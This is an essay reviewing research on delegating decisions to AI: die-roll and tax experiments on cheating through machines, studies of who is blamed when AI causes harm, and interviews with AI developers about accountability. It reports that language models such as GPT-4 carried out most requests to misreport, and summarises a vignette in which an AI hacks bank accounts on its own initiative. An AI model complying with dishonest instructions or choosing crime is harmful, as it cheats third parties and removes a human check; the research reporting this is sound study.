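The researchers used a common test of honesty. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen, reported each result and earned one US cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, so honest reports always earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60. A screen gives less privacy than a real die, which tends to make people more honest. The stakes are tiny, but earlier studies found that cheating at this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices.

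In the first experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had to let a simple program report for them. Each person who delegated had one of three ways to instruct the program.

- Explicit rules: for each of the six faces of the die, the participant entered the number the program should report.
- Training data: the participant picked one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from. One set was honest, one contained some cheating and one contained nothing but sixes.
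- A goal: the participant set a dial with seven positions, running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

A second experiment, with 801 people, made delegation optional. The results were almost the same.

| Who reported the rolls | Honest | 95% confidence interval, delegation compulsory | 95% confidence interval, delegation optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
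| Program with explicit rules | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Program with chosen training data | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Program with a goal | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Between a third and a half of people set the dial to full profit, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. That is more than a quarter of the group even if the fraction refers only to those who cheated. Random turning would have put only about 14% of people at full profit, one of the dial's seven positions, though it would have produced close to the observed rate of honesty, since only one position was honest. The pattern also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

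Differences in what people knew, could choose or could earn explain little of the gap between the groups. Everyone could choose honesty and received the same payment per point. The people who picked training data probably understood its effect, because when the researchers asked a separate group what each data set would make the program do, the most common answers were right. So the way people gave the instruction seems to have changed their behaviour, even though what they could gain had hardly changed.

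### Profiting without asking for a lie

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that people turn down profitable lies partly because they don't want to see themselves, or have others see them, as dishonest. Somebody who enters "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while somebody who turns a dial to profit leaves the program to work it out. *Tempted to cheat?*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview with two of the researchers, compares using the dial to asking someone to keep your tax bill down and "looking the other way", instead of telling them exactly how to lie on the form.

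The order of the three interfaces fits this account, but two of the results do not. Honesty fell even among people who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected because people who write a rule cannot deny what they told the machine to do. The researchers had also predicted that more people would delegate when the interface was vague, but about half did so whichever interface they had. Even if people wanted cover for cheating, they were no more likely to delegate when the interface offered it.

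Some participants may also have taken the dial's "maximize profit" setting as permission to maximise profit, and thought they were using the program as intended. Köbis and colleagues got similar results with other labels, "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", but those labels also present profit as a legitimate goal.

Evidence about what people felt would help decide between these explanations. The researchers asked participants how guilty and how responsible they felt, and how much they feared punishment, but found no clear interpretation of the answers. Their experiments show that people cheat much more through a vague interface, but not that those people felt less responsible.

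### Instructions in ordinary language

People usually instruct an AI agent by writing to it. In a third study, 390 people reported die rolls themselves and also wrote instructions for a human delegate and for a chatbot. The writers said that 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, about the same as with explicit rules. Independent readers put the figure at 40%. Cheating was less common than with the dial, even though anyone could simply have written "make me as much money as you can". For an operator who writes prompts, 25% to 40% is probably a better guide than 85%.

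The researchers also did not find that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. They repeated the study with a task closer to ordinary life, in which 695 people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income. A 35% tax on declared income went to the Red Cross, a charity participants strongly supported. On average, participants intended human delegates to declare 85.0% of their income and machines to declare 82.9%. That difference is statistically reliable but small, and independent readers could not detect it in the wording of the instructions.

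Zoe Rahwan, one of the lead researchers, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary that AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". The die-roll experiments support this when people who delegate to a machine are compared with people who act for themselves. There is much weaker evidence that a machine creates more distance than a human intermediary would. If a letting company gives a vague order, the vagueness may matter more than whether an AI agent or a human debt collector receives it.

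One supplementary experiment did find a difference between human and machine delegates. People chose a human or machine delegate after seeing how each had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest delegates of both kinds, but were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

### What the delegates did

Human delegates complied with requests to cheat less often than machines did. Köbis and colleagues paid 975 people to carry out the die-roll instructions, with a bonus of up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer wanted. When the writer wanted full cheating, 42% of the human delegates complied, compared with 93% of the responses from OpenAI's language model GPT-4. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%. The gap remained when the researchers gave people the instructions meant for machines and vice versa.

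This gap can increase cheating even if nobody's intentions get worse. In the die-roll study, 110 of the 780 instructions asked for full cheating. If human delegates carried out 42% of those, that would be about 46, compared with about 102 at GPT-4's rate. A human employee who refuses an order is a safeguard, and a deployer who replaces that employee with an AI agent removes it, perhaps without noticing.

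The researchers then tried to get four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) to refuse to misreport. They added either a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting this particular task was dishonest, or a flat ban on misreporting. They put the message either in the system prompt, which holds a company's standing instructions to the model and is hidden from users, or at the end of the user's message. The ban at the end of the user's message worked best in both tasks. In the die-roll task, it was the only combination of message and placement that stopped the three newer models from mostly complying, while any of the six combinations made GPT-4 mostly honest. It was easier to get the models to refuse in the tax task, where any of the three messages at the end of the user's message was enough for every model except Llama.

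The researchers ran the guardrail tests on the die-roll task in December 2024 and January 2025. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the compliance rates are weak evidence of how current models behave. The best guardrail also has a practical problem that applies to any model. People who want to cheat will not add a ban on cheating to their own requests, so the software maker would have to add it, and would have to know in advance which kind of dishonesty to forbid.

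Deployers might choose a restricted agent for their own benefit. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model people who can delegate to an AI that cannot betray a partner. If others can see the restriction, they can trust the user, so people who would otherwise expect betrayal can cooperate. Selfish people then exploit the users of restricted AI, do better than those users, and become more common until nobody wants the restricted AI. One way out in the model is for people to refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is unrestricted, but some people can hardly refuse, such as a tenant dealing with a landlord's agent.

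### People who program an agent in advance

In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented by autonomous agents*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the people who give instructions. They ran four online experiments with 791 people in all, and the first three used two games about sharing. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 20 lottery tickets for a $30 prize, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The impunity game is the same except that the proposer keeps their share even after a refusal, so they have no selfish reason to be generous.

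Some participants played directly, while others programmed an agent by entering their decisions beforehand for software to carry out exactly. Proposers who programmed an agent offered 7.2 tickets on average, and those who played directly offered 6.4. In the second experiment, participants received an offer of only two or three tickets. It was accepted by 62% of those playing directly and 39% of those acting through an agent.

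De Melo and colleagues argue that programming an agent makes people think about every situation that might arise, and that people rely on norms such as fairness to keep their answers consistent. They tested this by asking a third group to enter their decisions in advance without an agent. That group accepted unfair offers 46% of the time, close to the 45% among people with agents and well below the 60% among people playing directly. The difference seems to come from deciding in advance rather than from using software.

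The second experiment also measured felt distance directly. People who programmed an agent felt further from the other player than people who played directly (3.2 versus 2.7 on a seven-point scale), yet they held out more firmly for a fair split. Greater felt distance evidently doesn't always weaken fairness. But turning down a bad offer protects one's own share, so it is a poor measure of concern for others.

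The fourth experiment has the same weakness. Participants sold mobile phones to a stubborn buyer whose offers followed a script, either directly or by teaching an agent with example decisions. Only 23% of those using agents reached a deal, compared with 44% of those negotiating directly. The final demands averaged 484 out of a possible 760 points with agents and 307 without. De Melo and colleagues describe this as a concern for fairness, but it could just as well be hard bargaining. Only the first experiment clearly shows people giving more to someone else, and the increase was less than one ticket in twenty (p = 0.043).

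The same researchers produced better evidence in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), which concerned self-driving cars. Participants chose between running the air conditioning for their own comfort and leaving it off to help the environment. In the first experiment, according to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, 96 Americans each played with three other people. Those who programmed the car beforehand cooperated more than those who made the choices as they drove. Carne, in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, reports five experiments with 1,225 people in total. The effect persisted when participants could reprogram the car along the way and also appeared in an abstract version of the game without cars.

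This time the explanation was that programming makes selfish short-term rewards less prominent to people. Gratch had expected AI representatives to make people more selfish, as human intermediaries had in earlier work, and said in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that the team was surprised. Other researchers found a similar effect in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022), where groups that had to contribute enough money to avert a shared loss succeeded more often when agents played for them. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also reports more cooperation among people who programmed a vehicle in advance.

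### Whether the two results conflict

These findings would be consistent if people keep to their norms when they give exact instructions but may abandon them when the instructions are vague. De Melo and colleagues deliberately gave their agents almost no autonomy, so most of their participants had to state each decision, while the people with the dial stated none. Another driving experiment also suggests that it matters how much the machine takes over. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado and colleagues (2023) had 150 pairs of people drive small robotic cars remotely. Automatic braking made drivers more likely to give way to each other, but drivers could stop returning the favour when they left the coordination itself to the machine.

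This explanation does not fit the results for people who wrote explicit rules for the die rolls. They decided in advance for every case, as de Melo's participants did, but their honesty fell from 95% to about 75%. By de Melo's account, it should have risen or stayed the same.

Part of the reason may be that 95% of people were already honest when reporting for themselves, so thinking harder about norms could hardly improve the result, whereas proposers who gave away 6.4 of 20 tickets could easily have given more. The games also involve different norms. People may picture another player when they divide tickets, but a false die roll takes a few cents from a research budget. The prominence of the reward could also matter. If programming leads people to behave better because they think less about the immediate gain, a dial labeled "maximize profit" draws their attention back to it.

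None of these experiments separates the explanations. Doing so would require combining the two designs, for instance by letting people play the sharing games through a dial that runs from fairness to profit. Until then, it is safer to conclude that the form of the instruction matters than that delegating to machines makes people better or worse. The rent agent could make a manager's treatment of tenants better or worse. A manager who has to decide beforehand what happens to a tenant with a disputed payment may settle on something fairer than an irritated clerk would on the day, but one who only sets a target for arrears never has to consider that tenant.

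De Melo and colleagues found that proposers offered 7.3 tickets to a human opponent but 6.3 to an agent playing on another person's behalf. Tenants who let an AI assistant answer the letting company might also be treated less generously.

### Sharing a decision with a machine

None of these studies established that people use machines to feel less responsible, but *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, by Tontrup and Sprigman, came closer. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient, and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Using ChatGPT made the experiment considerably longer and offered no extra money. About 35% used it anyway, and they gave recipients significantly less than the others.

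People with a more generous disposition were more likely to involve the AI, which makes sense if they have more guilt to avoid, and which counts against the explanation that selfish people were the ones who chose it. Those who thought the AI bore more responsibility were also more likely to use it. As a control, Tontrup and Sprigman replaced ChatGPT with an ordinary program that followed the same procedure, to isolate the effect of seeing the AI as a responsible party. The study is good evidence that some people will give up time to share a selfish decision with an AI. But the link between using the AI and thinking it responsible is a correlation, and people who wanted to use it may have talked themselves into thinking it responsible.

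Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, assigned people to a partner instead of letting them choose. In a laboratory in Jena, a decider could take €12 and leave a recipient €2, or give each of them €10. Some people decided alone. Others decided with a human partner or a computer, and the unequal split happened only if both chose it. Any decider could therefore guarantee the equal split, unlike the people in Falk and colleagues' mouse groups. Participants knew that the computer picked each option as often as people had in earlier sessions.

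Before learning the outcome, deciders rated how responsible they felt for it, from 0 to 100. Those with a human partner averaged 14 points lower than those deciding alone (95% confidence interval: 8 to 20 points). Those with a computer partner averaged about 2 points lower still, a difference too small to distinguish the two kinds of partner. A computer seems to have reduced people's sense of responsibility about as much as another person did, even though a computer can't share the blame in any ordinary sense.

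People chose selfishly most often with a human partner, less often with a computer and least often when deciding alone, but the differences were not statistically significant. With only about 61 deciders in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. People deciding alone expected to feel about 5 points guiltier over an unequal split than those with a human partner, but the confidence interval (−6 to 16) included zero.

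Strobel and Kirchkamp's *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (2017), a conference version of the paper, reported a strong effect on felt responsibility, but the abstract of the 2018 version reports none. The only clear difference between human and computer partners in the later version was that people felt 19 points more responsible for the second decider's earnings when a computer made that person's choice. This is probably because the second person was still in the room and still being paid, but no longer had any say.

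Kirchkamp and Strobel found that people felt less responsible but did not clearly act differently, while Köbis and colleagues found a large change in conduct but no clear change in feelings. None of these experiments found both changes in the same people, though Tontrup and Sprigman's correlation comes closest.

### From small games to working agents

Most of the participants were Americans recruited online, and those in Jena were mostly students. None of the researchers set out to study professional builders. A builder should know better than most people what a program does when told to maximise profit, and can test it before anyone depends on it, so a builder has less excuse for being surprised by the result. But participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating on the die rolls, and a company that evicts tenants faster may gain far more.

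In these games, the person giving the instruction also kept the money. The letting company's operator earns a salary and does not keep the overdue rent, so greed is a less likely motive. The operator's manager wants arrears to fall, but none of the experiments with machines tested the effect of a nearby authority, as Milgram's experiments did.

Most of the experiments also involved one person and one machine, or at most two decision-makers. Inside a company, the instruction passes through several people. Management sets a target, the operator turns it into a prompt, and the software maker has already chosen the default settings. Each can leave the awkward part of the instruction for the next to specify. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people keep the option not to delegate, and 74% of participants in their language studies said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future. An employee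 whose job is to run the agent may not have that option.

Köbis and colleagues mention a real rental-pricing algorithm that was marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Justice Department sued its maker, RealPage, in August 2024 over what it called an algorithmic pricing scheme that harmed millions of renters. The case fits the pattern of a broad profit goal with a harmful result. But the landlords who used the software may have welcomed not having to ask for price-fixing, or they may not have understood how it set their rents. The marketing slogan isn't enough to tell which.

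## Experiments on who gets the blame

A landlord who feels no guilt about letting software set the rent may still worry about what a judge, a reporter or a tenant will say. Other people's blame gives even someone without a guilty conscience a reason to take care, but anyone who expects to escape blame loses that reason. Suppose an engineer is deciding whether to add a check that would prevent a wrongful eviction. Let k be the time and trouble of adding it, m the value the engineer places on sparing the tenant, L the harm to the engineer from being blamed for the eviction, and s the probability of that blame. The check is worth adding if m + sL > k. With k = 5, m = 2 and L = 10, it is worth adding when the chance of blame is above 30%. If the chance drops from 40% to 20%, the engineer will leave the check out, while caring about the tenant as much as before.

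Bartling and Fischbacher's deciders responded to this kind of incentive, delegating far more often when receivers could punish them. But blame gives the engineer no added reason to include the check if all of it goes to the operator, who cannot change the software.

### Orders, vague requests and subordinates

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with 689 participants in Britain and the United States. Participants read a short story in which a widely used AI talks with a user called Henry Brown and then robs the fictional Zonda National Bank by hacking hundreds of accounts. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on several scales, including how far it had caused the losses and how much blame it deserved. They rated each party separately, so they could blame the AI more without blaming Brown less.

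When Brown told the AI to break into the accounts, he got 87 points of blame and the AI got 47. When he only asked it to "generate money quickly" and the AI chose hacking by itself, he got 50 and the AI got 74. So the vague request did reduce his blame, and the people who cheated through Köbis and colleagues' profit dial might have been right to expect less blame for using it. But in another version, Brown asked for nothing and only mentioned his political ambitions, and the AI went after money and influence. He still got 49 points, which suggests that much of the blame he got for the vague request had little to do with the request itself.

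Those figures compare leaving the choice to a machine with ordering the crime outright. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, compared leaving the choice to a machine with leaving it to another person, in a study of 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In their vignette, a general sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory, and the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. The pilot was an experienced human in half the stories and an autonomous AI system in the rest.

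Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human pilot, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. They held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human, by 0.58, 0.70 and 0.73 respectively. Kneer and Christen write that people partly excuse commanders who work with an autonomous system, but this holds only when those commanders are compared with a human pilot who drops the bomb himself.

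Kneer and Christen's average ratings for the general and the pilot combined hardly differed between the two versions. They connect this with what the philosopher John Danaher calls a retribution gap, where people want to punish somebody for a harm although nobody deserves it, and so risk picking a scapegoat. However, the experiment measured moral responsibility and did not ask whether anyone should be punished.

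If these results about hacking and war crimes also apply to rental property, a manager who leaves evictions to an AI agent will get less blame for a wrongful eviction than one who orders it, but more than one whose employee sends the notice.

### When nobody knows who made the mistake

In both vignettes, readers know who chose the harmful act, but inside a company this is often unclear. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people about a two-member team that processes bank loans. An internal investigation finds that the team has made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they can repay, but does not establish which member made it. Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a slider from 0 to 100.

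People held a human more responsible when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another person. The difference was between 7 and 14 points, or 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations, and was about as large for wrong file numbers as for falsified financial information. It also appeared when participants imagined themselves in the team. In the fourth experiment, they gave themselves 56 points with an AI teammate and 45 with a human colleague, compared with 64 and 55 when they judged somebody called Jo.

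Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see an AI as less free to choose. In the second experiment, perceived autonomy accounted statistically for 5.3 of the 12.2 points. But participants answered the autonomy questions after assigning responsibility, so some may have picked answers that justified their earlier ones. Still, the explanation fits the bank robbery, where the AI got much more blame when it had chosen the crime itself.

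A single slider can't show whether people consider the human more responsible or don't consider the machine responsible at all. It also doesn't let participants answer that both members are fully responsible, a view Kiener would defend. Kirchkamp and Strobel used separate ratings and real money, and found that deciders felt about as responsible with a computer partner as with a human one. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants also lost nothing by accepting responsibility for loans they had never processed. The experiments are better evidence of how people divide responsibility than of how much responsibility they feel.

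### Punishment with real money

A rating costs neither the person who gives it nor the person who receives it any money. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) instead let participants reward or punish each other with money, partly because they think punishment deters people more than blame alone does. At a German university, 149 people solved ten visual puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count towards a third person's pay. For some the delegate was another participant, and for others it was an algorithm that made mistakes at the same rate as the people in the room. One randomly chosen answer decided whether the third person got a bonus. The third person could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4, and set the amounts in advance for every combination of choice and outcome.

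| Who gave the wrong answer | Average change to the decider's pay |
|---|---|
| The decider, who could have used a machine | +€0.85 |
| The machine | +€1.30 |
| The decider, who could have used another person | +€0.73 |
| The other person | +€0.83 |

Deciders who relied on the machine got significantly more than those who relied on themselves (p = 0.041). Delegating to a person brought no significant benefit (p = 0.56). Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people evade punishment, which seems to contradict the result for the general.

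The contradiction is weak, because Feier and colleagues do not report a direct test of whether delegating to a machine helped deciders more than delegating to a person. The gain from delegating was about 44 cents with a machine and 10 cents with a person. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 27 cents for the 35-cent difference between these gains, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.2. Using the machine also brought deciders 32 cents more after a right answer (p = 0.106), so recipients may simply have liked the choice to use it. On average, recipients paid deciders extra even after failures, so the gain from using the machine was a larger reward rather than a smaller penalty.

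The harm was also an honest mistake, and deciders gained nothing directly from it. This may be why delegating to a person did so little to protect the delegator here, although it shifted most of the punishment in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, where the decider profited from the unfair split.

Deciders don't seem to have expected leniency. 56% delegated to the machine and 46% to another person, but the difference was not significant, and people mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles. If they didn't expect leniency, it can't have made them careless, but Feier and colleagues warn that this could change once people know about it.

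### A careless developer

In their fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the bank robbery scenario. Participants read that the developer had not tested the system to current standards, and that experts thought proper tests could have revealed the problem. They also read that Brown had gone grocery shopping while the AI worked, although the developer expected users to supervise it continuously.

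The developer was furthest from the hacking, but participants rated its causal role at 82, compared with 73 for the AI and 38 for Brown. Brown's causal rating had been 51 in the earlier study without a developer. His blame rating also fell, and both drops were about 0.4 standard deviations. The table gives the blame ratings for the stories in which the AI chose to hack, including one from a fifth study that described the AI's parts separately.

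| What participants read | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No developer mentioned | 50 | 74 | – |
| Developer had not tested properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| AI made up of a language model and a tool that carries out actions | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) | – |

Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story reduces blame only for other humans, but the evidence for this is thin. The AI's blame also fell, and its drop did not differ significantly from Brown's. Brown's own drop only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044), in a comparison of groups from separate studies. He lost more blame when the story had no developer and listed two machine components instead. Listing more contributors, human or machine, may be enough to reduce the user's share of the blame. A letting company might likewise be blamed less for a wrongful notice if it explains the error by describing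 its model, its payment matcher and its mailing tool.

Brown still received 88 points of blame when he had ordered the hacking himself, even with a developer in the story. In that version, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, and had released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants gave the developer 78 points of blame for this, about the same as the 82 for not testing properly. If real builders can expect similar treatment, avoiding tests that might reveal problems would not reduce their blame. But the user was a criminal in only one of the two stories, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of what the developer knew.

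In both versions, participants were told that the developer had been careless. Carro and Lagnado did not test a developer who had taken every reasonable precaution, so participants may have given high ratings more because the developer was negligent than because the developer built the system.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the people who operate automated systems can absorb blame in a similar way, except that this protects the technology and harms the operators.

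One of her cases is a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a woman crossing the road with her bicycle. A safety driver was at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed the driver glancing down until just before the impact. Soon after, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible.

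Two months after the crash, a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board described failures in the software, which had misidentified the pedestrian. Uber's system also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. When Elish wrote, the safety driver was the one who might face a charge of vehicular manslaughter.

The safety driver was not obviously blameless, since police said she had been streaming a television show. But Elish argues that the focus on her hid the decisions of people who had at least as much control over the car. It also hid how badly her job was designed, because people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely needs intervention and then taking over within seconds.

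Rules can make this worse. US aviation regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. A software maker could create the same arrangement by having the rent agent ask its operator to approve every batch of notices.

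Elish thinks that blame sometimes goes beyond the operator, as it did after the Therac-25 overdoses, when it reached the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, apart from patients' reports of pain, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the press took up the story. She thinks crumple zones are more likely straight after a sudden, highly publicised accident. Her evidence is a few well-known accidents and their news coverage, which can illustrate the pattern but can't establish how common it is.

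### When blame reaches the builder

Like the safety driver, Brown left an automated system unwatched when he went shopping. Yet participants blamed Brown less than half as much as the developer, the opposite of what a crumple zone would produce, possibly because supervising the car was the safety driver's job, whereas Brown was an ordinary customer. In this respect, the rent agent's operator is more like the safety driver.

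The order in which people learn the facts may also affect whom they blame. Carro and Lagnado's participants learned about the developer's poor testing and Brown's absence at the same time. After the Tempe crash, the public saw the video of the safety driver weeks before the Safety Board described the software. Like those early viewers, Nyilasy and colleagues' participants knew that something had gone wrong but not why, and they put more of the responsibility on the human.

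So people seem likely to blame the nearest human when that person ordered the harm, when that person was assigned to supervise and failed, or when the cause is still unclear. They seem more likely to blame the builder once they learn what the builder neglected. None of these studies tested the effect of timing directly, which would require telling the same people the story in stages and asking them to rate blame again at each stage. If the effect is real, whether a software maker is blamed depends heavily on whether anyone outside the company examines its testing records, and a maker that expects those records to stay private has less reason to test.

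### Judges, employers and builders

Carro and Lagnado study ordinary people's judgements partly because courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm. But readers of a vignette are told the facts, while in court the parties dispute them, and a judge has to apply legal duties and decide who pays. Elish also writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability.

Vignettes tell us even less about how employers assign blame. A letting company that investigates a wrongful notice may have set staffing too low for anyone to read the notice, and disciplining the operator could spare its managers from being questioned about that decision. The participants had no such interest in the outcome. They also had no software of their own to defend, so their answers do not show whether builders would accept the blame that strangers assign to them, or even expect any.

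## Interviews and surveys with AI developers

Only the people who build AI can describe what they knew, what they tried to change and what they considered someone else's job, whereas vignette studies ask readers whom they would blame. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI, all but one of them men, from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects on four continents. The interviews predate the spread of AI agents, and participants described projects including machine translation, speech recognition and computer vision.

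### How modular software divides knowledge

Programmers usually build large systems from modules, self-contained parts designed so that other people can use them without knowing how they work. This lets many people, often in different organisations, work on a system at once. A camera system that spots intruders at a power plant might begin as academic research, become a free model in an open-source library, and reach the plant through a contractor who retrains it on site.

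The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they thought preventing it was somebody else's job, almost always someone at another point in this chain. A researcher near the start had devised a general procedure for improving models. When asked which uses would concern him, he could name only abuses that apply to any machine learning. An engineer in the middle had assembled translation demos from other people's components. He knew that translations could be biased, but he didn't expect anyone to check a demo for bias. He assumed that the next engineer would know about the problem, and left final responsibility with the client who deployed the service.

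A technical lead near the end of the chain built virtual-reality software for defence clients. He worried about flaws in the code and was glad that his company vetted its customers. But he also liked having programme managers deal with them, because he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". The company was changing its process to keep him out of conversations with customers entirely. He is a clearer case of bureaucratic distance than the translation engineer, because he could have learned more about the customers and thought that he shouldn't. The translation engineer may have had no way to learn what a client would do with his demo.

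### Agency, capability and responsibility

Ethics guidelines often ask engineers to consider how their systems might cause harm. Widder and Nafus report that interviewees often saw this as outside their agency, capability or responsibility. An employer would have to remove each of these obstacles in a different way.

Some people lacked knowledge. A student building cancer-detection software could not judge the limits of his data because he didn't know how the X-ray images had been taken. Other people had no say in decisions. One man learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but wished he could have taken part in it. A third group had not been given responsibility for ethics, and only this group resembles diffusion of responsibility. One engineer said that nobody had given him time for responsible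 AI or told him to worry about it. A user-experience researcher thought that someone like him, who talked to customers, might fill in the ethics assessment better than an engineer, but it was not his role.

Even in that group, the employer had decided how people spent their hours. Widder (2023) argues in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, a summary of the research, that dividing up the knowledge needed for ethical work also makes it harder to feel responsible for that work. That is plausible, but interviews can't establish whether the lack of knowledge or the weaker sense of responsibility came first. People who feel less responsible may also ask fewer questions, and so know less.

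The interviewees were more willing to connect themselves with harm when they thought about their work from outside their professional roles. One, who worked on a general-purpose AI framework, found it hard when acquaintances asked whether he was helping to kill people with drones, because militaries did use AI for that. Another wanted his employer to tell him where his software was used and for what purpose.

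The clearest case involves the only woman in the sample. A client had asked her team to track garment workers on video, under the name "object tracking". She watched the footage and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised that the software would record someone taking a break as doing nothing. Her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only one who inspected the data. It is a single case, but it fits the evidence from drone crews that seeing people on a screen can affect viewers even when they are far away.

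*This is Just a Prototype*, an earlier interview study of software projects run like startups, found a similar pattern. Developers felt most responsible for fixing bugs and meeting project goals. They also had ethical concerns, but these did not affect how they worked.

### What located accountability would require

Widder and Nafus's remedy comes from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who in 2002 proposed "located accountability", the idea that each person should answer for their relationships with the people they work with directly. Nobody can see a whole system, so it makes little sense to ask every engineer to foresee every harm. The maker of the rent agent would have to ask letting companies how rent payments reach them, tell them which kinds of payment it had not tested, and act on what they reported back, but it would not have to predict each wrongful notice.

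Widder and Nafus describe three ways to move towards this, which differ in how much modularity they keep. The mildest uses model cards, documents that describe a model's uses and limits. The card would stay with the software, and each company that handled it would add what it had learned. In a stronger version, customers would question their suppliers and write obligations into contracts, as they do for physical goods. Engineers can also make a harmful use harder, even if they can't prevent it. One interviewee's team had removed parts of a tool that made it too easy to turn face detection, which finds a face, into facial recognition, which identifies the person.

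The most radical option is to give up modular development and build software with the people it will affect. Widder and Nafus give the example of a patient intake form that researchers and community health workers in North Carolina developed through 19 months of weekly meetings and six months of biweekly ones. Few companies would spend that long on a form, but the milder options also have problems. In *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) warns that model cards and similar practices favour what people can quantify and can push lived experience aside. At some of the interviewees' companies, contractors already filled in the cards as paperwork.

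In a later analysis, *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) write that AI supply chains lack the modularity that would let people isolate a failure and correct it easily. This is compatible with Widder and Nafus's account of modularity, which describes how people divide their work rather than what happens when something breaks. If the model company updates its model, the rent agent may start reading payment references differently, although nobody at the software maker has touched the payment matcher. Each team can then truthfully say that its own part has not changed or has passed its tests, but if Hopkins and colleagues are right, that is a worse excuse in AI than in ordinary software.

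They also argue that the response to a harm depends on where people stand in the chain and how much power they have. They distinguish recourse, repair, reparation and prevention, and work through a healthcare example under three market structures, from a single integrated company to a free market of separate suppliers. Located accountability would give an engineer better information, but whether the engineer could act on it would still depend on the employer and the contracts.

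### Developers who gave their software away

Open-source developers have unusually little control over what others do with their work. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed eleven people involved in a project for making deepfakes, videos that replace one person's likeness with another's. According to a 2019 study they cite, 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography. The project's leaders publicly opposed that use and banned people who asked for help with it.

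Several interviewees thought they could do little more. The licence allowed anybody to use the code for any purpose, and a programmer could remove any filter or watermark. One interviewee said other tools would have appeared "whether or not I participated". Another pointed out that nobody blames a paint manufacturer for an offensive painting.

These arguments are partly right, but they treat control as all or nothing. The leaders had applied the licence themselves. One interviewee thought that built-in restrictions would stop many people, because those who wanted pornography usually had no interest in how the software worked. The leaders' best reply was that users would move to an unrestricted copy of the project, run by people with no rules. The interviews cannot show whether restrictions would have reduced the harm overall.

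One leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses of the software from crash reports. He tried not to read those details because the reports helped him improve the software, though he conceded that one could argue for banning the users. He had information and some power but chose to avoid the details, which is closer to moral disengagement than anything in the 27 interviews. However, he believed he could not stop such people, and nobody measured whether avoiding the details eased his conscience.

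Outside pressure changed the project's conduct, which suggests that accountability can influence people who feel little guilt. After Google removed the project from search results and the code-hosting site GitHub put it behind a login page, its leaders published their ethical statement, cleared pornographic images from old discussions and adopted a code of conduct. One leader said he would not feel particularly bad about a misuse he disagreed with, but that it would bother him if it spread widely with the project's name attached.

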